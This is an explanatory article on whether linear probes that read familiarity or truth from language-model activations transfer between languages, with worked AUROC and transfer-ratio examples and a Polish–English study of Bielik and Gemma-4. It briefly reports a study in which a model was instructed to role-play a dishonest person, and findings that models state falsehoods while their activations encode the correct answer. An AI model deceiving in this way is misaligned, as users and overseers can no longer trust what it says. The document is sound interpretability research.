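# Does a probe of what a language model knows work when the question is asked in another language?

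## Reading what a model knows from its activations

While answering a question, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a name appeared in the model's training data, or whether a statement the model has just processed is true. Most of this work has used English, so it leaves open whether a probe trained in one language works in another, and what a failure would mean.

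Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, posed this question with pairs of Polish prompts. One prompt asks about a known person, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski ("Kim jest Robert Lewandowski?"), and the other asks the same question about an invented person with a plausible Polish name, such as Roman Lewandowicz. A probe learns from many such pairs to tell known people from invented ones, and is then tested on the same names with the question in English ("Who is Robert Lewandowski?"). If it succeeds, whatever it reads does not depend on the Polish words around the name. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might store what it knows about Lewandowski separately for each language, or the probe might have picked up a feature of the Polish wording unrelated to knowledge.

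### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

Before a model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector step by step. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, write the update as

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + g_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

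where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $g_\ell$ stands for the computation in that layer. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives, and it works out the addition from the token itself and the tokens before it, never from later ones. LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in several of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

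Only the hidden state at the last token of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, so many studies read hidden states there, at the prompt point, before the model generates any of its answer. Kyriakou and colleagues take a second reading at the last token of the answer. Studies of true and false statements usually give the model one statement and read the hidden state at its final token.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a probability:

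$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length, $b$ a single offset, and $p$ the estimated probability that the label applies, for example that the person is known. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and does not change the model. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a given state lies. Brzezinka takes $h$ from the layer where the probe does best in cross-validation, whereas Kyriakou and colleagues let the probe learn a weighted average of all layers.

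AUROC, the most common score for such a probe, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. With 42 known and 42 invented names there are 1,764 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 means that the probe puts about 18 of them in the wrong order. Because AUROC depends only on order, it would not change if a change of language lowered every value of $w \cdot h + b$ by the same amount. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 could still fall badly, because known names would drop below the cut-off. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a probe transfers only because one reports AUROC and the other accuracy.

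### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers use the word "knowledge" for at least four different labels, and a change of language does not affect them all alike.

The label in the Lewandowski example is entity familiarity. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, on famous, obscure and invented Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 42 of each. Brzezinka counted a name as known if it was famous, without first checking what the model could recall about it.

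Answerability is a property of a whole question. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) pairs questions that rest on a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", with sound versions, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" Familiarity does not help to tell these two questions apart, since both companies are famous. It could help a great deal with another of the paper's data sets, in which the unanswerable questions are about entities that do not exist.

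In a third group of studies, the probe predicts whether a statement is true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a widely used collection of such statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) and "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density" (false).

The remaining label is whether the model's own answer is correct, which a judge decides after the model has answered. Translating the text into Japanese doesn't change whether a premise is false, a sentence is true or an athlete is invented, but it may well change whether the model answers correctly. When Kyriakou and colleagues put parallel questions to Llama 3.1 8B in several languages, it answered 38% correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. If the questions are the same, at least 24% of them must have a different label in the two languages. A lower score for a correctness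 probe in Japanese therefore reflects a real change in what the probe has to predict, and possibly also a failure of the probe.

Fixed labels also have a weakness, because they record what is true in the world, or what the people who built the data assumed, rather than what the model knows. A model may recognise a name in English but not in Thai, and the label will still be "known" in both languages.

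A probe for familiarity is a poor guide to whether a model's answer will be right, in any language. In Brzezinka's study of Bielik, a linear probe separated known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. Yet under a strict judge the four models, from smallest to largest, answered fully correctly about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient marking scheme raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models tended to identify the athlete correctly and then add invented achievements, such as a world championship for Lewandowski. Some answers failed the strict test because they hit a length limit, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, since much of it remains under the lenient scheme, which forgives truncation.

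### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

A high probe score shows that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it when it answers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, attributes this gap to the fact that the probe is trained after the model, without reference to the model's original task. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could learn to predict a property that the model had no use for, because it never varied in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

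According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered the correct answer from a model's hidden states in cases where the model itself gave a false one. The Bielik models have a nearly perfect familiarity signal, but Brzezinka counted only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented. Xiao and colleagues told models that a question might contain a false premise. With this hint, the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on false-premise questions in Vietnamese rose from 19.7% to 44.2%. They conclude that models underuse what a probe can find in them. That is plausible, but the hint also gives the model a new reason to be suspicious, so the gain may not come only from unused knowledge. Changing the activations and observing the effect on the answer gives stronger evidence that a model uses the information in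 them.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model's activations encode the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task is to predict a randomly assigned tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On ELMo, a language model of that period, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was marginally more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached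 most of that accuracy by memorising words. This is one reason why linear probes are the common choice. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same method to part-of-speech data in African languages.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. For questions about people, a simpler substitute is to shuffle the labels and see how high the AUROC still gets. Brzezinka did this many times, choosing the best layer again after each shuffle, and found that 5% of the shuffled runs scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.74. With 32 to 60 layers per model and only 84 names per comparison, some layer will usually score well by luck. An AUROC of 0.72 would therefore be very weak evidence in such a study, while 0.99 is well above the range found by shuffling.

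Shuffling guards against luck and memorisation, but a probe can still pick up a real pattern in the data that is unrelated to knowledge. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to detect grammatical category but may be detecting individual words. A familiarity probe could similarly respond to how a name is spelled. Testing in a second language helps check for this, because a cue specific to Polish wording should not help in English. The check is weaker when the names stay the same in both languages.

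### Where languages meet inside the model

On the usual account, the early layers of a multilingual model process each language differently, the middle layers represent meaning in a form the languages largely share, and the last layers turn the result back into words of the language in use. The shared form is a reason to expect a probe trained in one language to work in another.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tracked the hidden states of LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 parallel sentences in each of English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. Plotted in two dimensions, the hidden states start in separate clusters by language, draw together towards the middle layers and separate again at the end. Dutch and Italian stay near English throughout, but Japanese and Korean do not fully merge with the others even in the middle layers. A sentence and its translation normally have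 more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences do. This difference shrank sharply when Tezuka and Inoue set 1,000 selected neurons to zero, 0.2% of the model's total. Doing the same to 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Probes follow the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues trained a probe at every layer in each of eight languages and tested it on the other seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer between languages was worst at the 3rd layer and best at the 19th, then declined in the final layers. In Llama models, transfer peaked somewhat earlier, around the middle layers.

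Researchers disagree about what the shared middle consists of. Some think the model converts its input into something close to English, works in that form and converts the result back. Others think the middle layers represent concepts in a format that belongs to no particular language. Kyriakou and colleagues reviewed this work in 2026 and found no consensus. For the first view, they cite Schut and colleagues (2025), who found that meaningful words pass through an English-centred space. For the second, they cite Shani and Basirat (2025), who found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers.

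Evidence from hidden states has not settled whether the space that languages share inside a model is centred on English or language-neutral. Tezuka and Inoue assume, following earlier work, that it is centred on English. They compute its centre by averaging English with one other language, so their results cannot test that assumption. Xiao and colleagues call the geometry they find language-neutral, because the same statements in different languages form parallel patterns. But they also take their transfer results as support for a model that "thinks" in an anchor language, which is English or, for Qwen, also Chinese. Under both views, a probe on the middle layers should transfer. An English-centred model should do worse on languages unlike English, but a language-neutral model presumably would too, because those languages often have less training text. Successful transfer shows that two languages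 have something in common at that layer, but not whether the common part is English.

### From English truth probes to a first test in German

The question of transfer between languages grew out of research on truth. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 English sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five of them and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. It averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLAMA2-7b, both open models from Meta, compared with 50% for guessing. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels, and training accuracy for OPT-6.7b fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. They tested only English but said they believed a classifier trained in one language would work in another, and left the test to future work.

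Trouble appeared first within English. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that the classifier failed once a statement contained the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions in the space of hidden states. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True affirmative statements lie towards $t_G + t_P$, true negated ones towards $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained on affirmative sentences alone learns a mixture of the two directions, and the $t_P$ part points the wrong way as soon as a "not" appears. Training on both kinds of sentence isolates $t_G$, which works for both.

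Bürger and colleagues then tested classifiers trained only on English hidden states from LLaMA3-8B on 600 German sentences. These were the first 50 statements from each of six data sets and their negations, machine-translated and checked by a native speaker. The classifiers still worked, and the accuracy of the one the paper proposes was "only a few percentage points lower" than on the English counterparts. Adding German to the analysis did not require a third direction either. Some of the small loss may be due to the classifier's cut-off between true and false. On English statements about cities, $t_G$ separated true from false with an AUROC of 1.0, but the classifier still made around 200 errors, nearly all on false statements.

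German was an easy first test because it is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet. Many of the words that decide whether a statement is true also hardly change in translation. In "John Atanasoff lebte in den U.S.A.", for example, the names of the man and the country are spelled exactly as in English.

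## What a transfer ratio measures

Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on English sentences and found that its accuracy was only a few points lower on German ones. They could instead have trained a second probe on German and compared both probes on the same German sentences. The same probe can look good by one comparison and poor by the other.

### The choice of denominator

Let $A_{s,t}$ be the AUROC of a probe trained on a source language $s$ and tested on a target language $t$ without retraining. When $s$ and $t$ are the same language, this is the own-language score. The transfer ratio is

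$$R = \frac{A_{s,t}}{A_{t,t}}$$

The denominator is the score that a probe trained in the test language reaches on the same test. Suppose that probes on some model, trained and tested in Polish and English, get these invented scores:

| | Tested on Polish | Tested on English |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Polish | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Trained on English | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The Polish-trained probe drops from 0.95 to 0.78 when the test is in English. But a probe trained on English reaches only 0.80 there, so the transfer ratio is 0.78/0.80, or 98%. Dividing instead by the Polish-trained probe's score on Polish gives 0.78/0.95, or 82%, which makes transfer look much worse. In the other direction, the English-trained probe has a transfer ratio of 95%, but dividing by its score on English gives 113%, which is above 100% because the Polish items are easier to sort.

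A ratio with the test language in the denominator can also exceed 1, for instance if the source language has more or cleaner training data, or if the test set is small and the scores fluctuate. Brzezinka reports ratios for six models, and the highest is 1.005, an excess small enough to be noise.

Xiao and colleagues measure transfer against the source language, noting that a probe trained on English fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer. The Khmer score is 89% of the English score, but some of the drop may not come from transfer, since a probe trained on Khmer might also score below 89% in Khmer. They also describe low-resource languages such as Khmer as transferring best in relative terms. This could be partly because a probe with a low score in the language it was trained on has less room to fall in other languages.

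Studies that compare a model's answers across languages, without looking at its activations, often divide by the source-language score too. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) divides the number of questions a model answers correctly in both languages by the number it answers correctly in the source language. If a model gets 80 questions right in English, 40 in Thai and 36 in both, transfer is 45% from English to Thai (36/80) and 90% from Thai to English (36/40).

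*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a measure of this kind also depends on the model's general ability. If a model has the same chance of answering any given question correctly in both languages, it loses nothing when the language changes. But if those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the measure is still only two thirds, because many correct answers in the source language were partly luck. It approaches 1 only as the model becomes nearly perfect in the source language.

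Subtracting one score from the other does not solve the problem. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the gap between English and other languages grew from 2.7 points for Google's Gemma-3-1B to 6.4 points for Gemma-3-27B. Yet Bajpai and colleagues found that, at any given level of English accuracy, the larger model did better in the other languages. The small model had a narrow gap because it had little accuracy to lose. A probe that barely works in the language it was trained in will show a small gap for the same reason.

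### Correcting for chance

A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. If the own-language score is 0.95, guessing in the other language still produces a transfer ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 53%. With an own-language score of 0.60, guessing produces 83%. The remedy is to subtract the chance level from both scores:

$$R_c = \frac{A_{s,t} - 0.5}{A_{t,t} - 0.5}$$

Brzezinka repeated the Polish–English test on names that the probe had not seen in either language, and the ratio for Gemma-4 models fell to between 74% and 93%. A ratio of 74% can mean that the probe lost more than half of its signal, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the own-language AUROC were 0.95, the cross-language AUROC would be 0.70. Out of 100 pairs of a known and an invented name, the own-language probe would put 95 in the right order, the transferred probe about 70, and guessing about 50. The transferred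 probe would keep only about 45% of the signal above chance. With the same ratio, it would keep 31% if the own-language AUROC were 0.80, and almost nothing if it were 0.68. A transfer ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the own-language score.

The amount to subtract for guessing depends on the type of score. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) takes the share of correct source-language answers that remain correct in the target language, subtracts the accuracy of guessing, and divides the result by one minus that accuracy. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026), a probe predicts what type of entity a name refers to, and guessing gives 25% accuracy. Four of the probe's scores at a late layer are close to that, between 27% and 32%. Rank correlations need no adjustment, since guessing gives a correlation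 of 0.

No correction to the ratio helps when the own-language probe fails. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes on XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to tell sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from copies with an agreement error. In four of seventeen languages, the probe did no better than guessing on its own language, with accuracies of 0.375 in Hindi, 0.433 in Urdu, 0.493 in Turkish and 0.497 in Arabic. A probe trained on another language that scored 0.5 on Hindi by guessing would get a transfer ratio of 133%. On Turkish, a cross-language accuracy of 0.52 would give a chance-corrected ratio of about −290%, because the denominator is slightly below zero. For languages like these, it is more sensible to report the two scores without a ratio.

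### A shifted threshold and a turned direction

A probe can fail in a new language either because all the hidden states have shifted by the same amount or because the direction that separates the classes has changed.

A probe might give true items a score of +2 and false items a score of −2 in one language, and classify everything above 0 as true. If all scores are 3 higher in a second language, true items score +5 and false ones +1. The probe then classifies everything as true, and its accuracy on a balanced set falls from 100% to 50%. Its AUROC is still 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting each language's average score would restore the accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on real hidden states.

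In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC over accuracy because several models they tested leaned strongly towards one verdict in some languages. But AUROC is unaffected by a shift in one language's scores only if it is calculated separately for each language. If the second language's scores were 5 higher, at +7 and +3, and a study pooled both languages, the second language's false items would outrank the first language's true items. The pooled AUROC would be 0.75, even though the AUROC for each language alone would be 1.

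In practice, a shift often comes with some loss of ranking. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained a probe on English mathematics problems to predict how often Alibaba's Qwen3-4B would solve each one. They kept all translations of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test. Across nine other languages, the English-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language, which gives a transfer ratio of 96%, or 89% after correction for chance. The predicted probabilities worsened far more, with an average distance from observed success rates of 0.125 for the English-trained probe and 0.031 for the own-language probes.

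Rescaling the scores with a single formula for all languages reduced that distance only to 0.099, because the mismatch differed from language to language. Some mismatch is to be expected, since the model solved 72% of the problems in English but only 15% in Swahili.

Transfer suffers more when the direction that separates true from false claims is rotated in the other language. Ahmad and colleagues give a toy example in which each hidden state has three numbers and a fixed read-out uses only the first. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so the first number separates them perfectly. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The first number is 4 or 6 for both kinds of claim, so the AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting the Arabic average of (5, 5, 0) does not help, because the first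 number is then −1 or +1 for both kinds. The second number still separates true from false claims perfectly in Arabic, so a newly trained probe would work, as would the old read-out after a 90-degree rotation of the centred points.

### How AUROC falls as the direction turns

For turns between 0 and 90 degrees, the loss is smaller than one might expect, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose the hidden states of true and false items in the test language form two spherical clouds of the same size. Within each cloud, each number in a hidden state varies independently around its class average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the average false item to the average true one, and let $d' = \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ be the distance between the averages in standard deviations.

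A probe from another language scores items along a direction $w$, scaled to length 1, which forms an angle $\theta$ with $\delta$. Along $w$, the class averages are only $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$ apart. Pick a random true item and a random false one, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is normally distributed with mean $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$ and variance $2\sigma^2$, because each score contributes $\sigma^2$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

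$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$. A mean shift does not appear in the formula, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels.

The best linear probe for the test language has $\theta = 0$. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.95, then $d'/\sqrt{2}$ is 1.645 and $d'$ is about 2.33. Probes at other angles would score as follows:

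| Angle | AUROC | Transfer ratio | Chance-corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 0.92 | 97% | 94% |
| 45° | 0.88 | 92% | 84% |
| 60° | 0.79 | 84% | 65% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 53% | 0% |

At 60 degrees, the distance between the classes along the probe's direction is halved, but the transfer ratio is still 84%. When the signal is stronger, the ratio stays high through larger turns. With an own-language AUROC of 0.99, a 45-degree turn lowers the AUROC to 0.95, a ratio of 96%. That is also the lowest ratio Brzezinka found for any Bielik model before holding out names. In this idealised picture, a ratio of 96% could occur even if the Polish and English directions differed considerably.

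Beyond 90 degrees the AUROC drops below 0.5, because the probe ranks items backwards. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which compares kinds of truth rather than languages. They told a model to play a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies, because telling the truth broke the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

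The angles in the table belong to an illustration and should not be inferred from real scores, because hidden states do not form spherical clouds. In the data of Ying and colleagues, they varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. In general, separation depends on the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction, divided by the spread along that direction, and the angle alone can be a badly misleading guide to this ratio. In an earlier version of their work, Ahmad and colleagues attributed failures outside English to a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one the model's output layer uses. When they measured the angle, it was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the measurement provided no information about the languages. They add that an angle of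 87 degrees can still allow excellent separation if the classes are far apart relative to the spread.

Ying and colleagues weight the comparison of two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data, so that dimensions in which the data hardly vary count for little:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

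On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC when probes were moved between data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For a study of languages that reports an angle, the weighted cosine would be the better choice.

### Rival explanations

The ratio alone does not show why it is high or low. The table lists the main possible causes and the measurement that would distinguish each from the others.

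| Ratio | Possible explanation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shared direction: the model marks the property in the same way in both languages | The ratio stays high under the next three tests |
| High | Correlated feature: the probe reads something that usually accompanies the label, such as how common a name is | Test items where feature and label come apart, such as rare real names and invented ones |
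| High | Shared surface cue: both versions contain the same spelling, digits or punctuation | Replace or transliterate the shared text, and try a classifier that sees only the characters |
| High | Repeated items: the probe met the same entities or facts in training | Use an item-disjoint split |
| Low | Information absent in the test language | New probes trained in that language fail at every layer |
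| Low | Information moved to another direction | A new probe succeeds at the same layer, while the old one has a low AUROC |
| Low | Information shared, but at another layer | Transfer recovers when probes from all layers are compared |
| Low | Threshold shifted | Accuracy is low but AUROC is high, and subtracting each language's average restores accuracy |

Layer choice alone can turn a high ratio into a low one. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions into 20 languages and trained probes to predict how hard people had found each problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes did best in their own language around layer 30 of 32, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual difficulty. Transfer to other languages was best around layer 16,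 at 0.78, and fell to about 0.61 at the late layers. Own-language scores were only 0.014 lower at the middle layers. The ratio is thus about 74% at the late layers and 97% at the middle ones. Brzezinka also used the layers with the best own-language scores, so part of the loss in the Gemma-4 models could come from that choice.

A low ratio at every layer would not rule out a shared direction, because a probe trained on one language may learn a mixture of a general direction and a language-specific one, as did the truth probes that failed on negated sentences. Training on several languages at once can help, just as adding negated sentences helped those probes. Paganelli and colleagues spread the same 2,100 training problems over ten languages instead of using English alone. The average AUROC on the nine non-English languages rose from 0.729 to 0.741, although the probe had only about 210 examples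 in each language. Some of the gain may come from having seen the test language, but a single direction evidently worked fairly well across these languages.

High transfer does not rule out language-specific directions either. Ying and colleagues found four directions that marked truth across all their kinds of statement and removed them from the hidden states. New probes could still recognise truth within one kind of statement, but their accuracy on the other kinds fell towards guessing. The hidden states had contained both general and specific directions, and a transfer score measures only whether the probe picked up enough of the general ones.

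It is hardest to establish that a probe failed because the model lacks the information. Rahbar's four failing probes each had 180 training examples, as many as nearly all the others, and the Basque probe reached 0.755 with only 163. Lack of data is therefore an unlikely explanation, although 180 examples may be enough for some languages and too few for others. But when Rahbar retrained each language's probe on all its data and added the resulting direction to the model's activations, the model's preference for grammatical sentences grew in sixteen of the seventeen languages. These must include at least three of the four where the probe had failed, so the model probably does represent agreement in them. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one would find. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which tests probes on mixed Hindi and English, therefore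 trains a small neural network alongside the linear probe.

### Why one average is not enough

A study of $n$ languages can produce $n$ own-language scores and $n(n-1)$ cross-language ones. Many studies reduce them to a single number. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), for example, subtracts the mean cross-language AUROC from the mean own-language one. Such an average is harmless if all pairs have similar scores, as they nearly did in Civelli and colleagues' study of 21 languages, where the standard deviation between pairs was only 0.024. But in Xiao and colleagues' study, probes trained on each of the other languages did worst on Khmer, which an average over eight languages would largely conceal.

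The full matrix also shows whether low transfer goes with poor own-language scores. In Rahbar's data, transfer was worse between languages with less similar grammars (a correlation of −0.66). But own-language accuracy fell in much the same way (−0.74), and the four languages with failed probes were among the five most unusual in the sample. Without them, the correlation shrank to −0.47. Rahbar does not conclude that bad probes caused the difference, because leaving out unusual languages also narrows the range of distances, which alone weakens a correlation.

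Each cell needs a confidence interval. With 42 known and 42 invented names, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05 around an AUROC of 0.95 and nearly ±0.10 around 0.80, so a difference of a few points between two such cells means little. Comparing the two probes on the same resampled items, as the speech study does, cancels some of the noise. The score is too unstable to use when one class has very few examples, and the study of mixed Hindi and English leaves out any transfer test with fewer than five.

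An interval for the whole matrix has to account for the dependence between its cells. Rahbar's seventeen languages form 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so one unusual language affects 32 results. When Rahbar resampled languages instead of pairs, the interval for the correlation of −0.47 ran from −0.77 to +0.18. In a related experiment, Rahbar added one language's probe direction to the activations while the model read another language, and the benefit seemed to shrink with distance. The p-value for that trend was 0.0006 with the 272 pairs treated as independent, but 0.155 with the seventeen languages as the unit of analysis.

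## Changing only the language of the question: Polish and English

The smallest change of language that still tests a probe is to keep the name and translate only the words around it. Brzezinka did this in a single-author preprint by switching between "Kim jest ...?" and "Who is ...?"

Brzezinka reused the athletes, cities, writers and musicians from the earlier study of Bielik, and tested known names against invented ones and, separately, against obscure ones. The test with obscure names is cleaner because all the names are real, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting names that look made up.

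The six models were four sizes of Bielik, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and two of Gemma-4, a multilingual family from Google. Brzezinka describes Bielik as Polish-native, but at least two of the four sizes were adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025, *Bielik v3 Small*) built the 1.5B and 4.5B versions by replacing Qwen2.5's tokeniser with one designed for Polish and training the result on 292 billion tokens, 237 billion of them Polish. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes the largest version in its subtitle as a multilingual model for European languages. The comparison with Gemma-4 is therefore between models with more and less Polish in their training, not between a Polish model and a multilingual one.

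### Training the probe and choosing its layer

Each contrast has 84 names for each model and type of entity. The model reads each question once, without answering, and Brzezinka records the hidden state at the prompt point in every layer. The Polish prompts end with "Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem" ("Answer in one sentence"), so the prompt point lies several tokens after the name. Brzezinka preferred this position in the earlier study because the hidden state at the name depends more on how rare the name's string of letters is.

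To score a layer, Brzezinka divides the names into five groups, trains a linear probe on four of them and applies it to the fifth. Each group is held out once, so every name gets a score from a probe that did not train on it. Brzezinka computes the layer's AUROC from these scores and selects the layer with the highest AUROC. A probe trained on the Polish prompts at that layer is then applied, without retraining, to the English prompts at the same layer. Brzezinka also repeats the procedure from English to Polish.

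Picking the best of many layers slightly inflates the own-language score. In the earlier study, Brzezinka estimated this effect by choosing the layer on a random half of the athletes and measuring AUROC on the other half, 200 times over. The average for the four Bielik models fell from 0.99–1.00 to 0.98–0.99. Their probes scored close to their best from about a fifth of the way through the network onwards, so the exact choice of layer matters little for Bielik. In Gemma-4-12B, the best layers for athletes were about two thirds of the way through. Civelli and colleagues, using a different model and task, found the weakest transfer much nearer the end. This makes a badly chosen layer a less likely cause of weak transfer in Gemma-4, though still a possible one.

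### The first result and its denominator

For telling known names from invented ones, the cross-language AUROC was 96% to 101% of Brzezinka's "within-language AUROC". The Bielik models ranged from 96.1% to 100.5%, and both Gemma-4 models were at about 98%. For telling known names from obscure ones, all six models ranged from 92% to 100%.

Brzezinka does not specify whether the within-language score is the one for the test language, as in the transfer ratio, or the one for the training language. The choice can't matter much for Gemma-4, whose average own-language scores in English and Polish differ by at most 0.034. That difference would change the ratio for a single transfer direction by about four points. Averaging the two directions cancels nearly all of this change, because each language's own score is then the denominator once under either definition. Brzezinka does not report the difference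 for Bielik, so the same check is not possible for that model.

### Names the probe has already seen

A larger problem is that the ratio compares scores from two different kinds of test. The own-language score was measured on names that were not in the probe's training data, but the cross-language score reused names from training. For example, a probe trained on a Polish question about Lewandowski was then tested on an English question about him.

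Suppose someone labelled the 84 names "known" or "invented" by tossing a coin. A hidden state in Gemma-4-12B has 3,840 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 84 names. The penalty on large weights that Brzezinka uses limits this memorising but does not rule it out. On new names in the same language, the coin-toss probe would score around 0.5. But if the hidden state for each name hardly changes when the stem switches to English, the probe would give the same names their memorised labels in English and score close to 1. The ratio would approach 200%, even though the probe had learned nothing about familiarity.

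Real labels are not random, and an own-language AUROC of 0.99 leaves almost no room for inflation in the Bielik models. There was more room in Gemma-4, so Brzezinka repeated the experiment with an item-disjoint split, training the probe in one language on four fifths of the names and testing it in the other language on the remaining fifth, then swapping the languages. The own-language score came from the same held-out names.

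| Models | Test names already seen in the other language | Test names new to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, four sizes | 96–101% | 98–100% |
| Gemma-4, two sizes | about 98% | 74–93% |

Gemma-4's probes must have learned something that works for new names after the stem they trained on but less well after the other stem. Harder names alone cannot explain Gemma-4's drop, because the own-language probe had to sort the same new names. Memorising accidents of the training names cannot explain it either, because that would not have helped the own-language probe with new names. On this evidence, much of the nearly perfect transfer in the first test was due to repeated names.

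Correcting for chance makes the loss larger. In the earlier study, Brzezinka reported average own-language scores in Polish of 0.85 for the smaller Gemma-4 model and 0.91 for the larger. If the rerun's scores were similar, the probe keeps only about 40% of its above-chance signal when the ratio is 74%, and a little over 80% when it is 93%. Brzezinka does not say whether these two ratios come from different models, contrasts or types of entity.

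The result held up for Bielik, but the test is too easy to reveal small differences between the languages. In the idealised model of two spherical clouds, with an own-language AUROC of 0.99, the Polish and English directions could be about 36 degrees apart and the cross-language AUROC would still be 98% of the own-language one. The rerun shows that Bielik's Polish and English directions overlap heavily, but not that they are the same.

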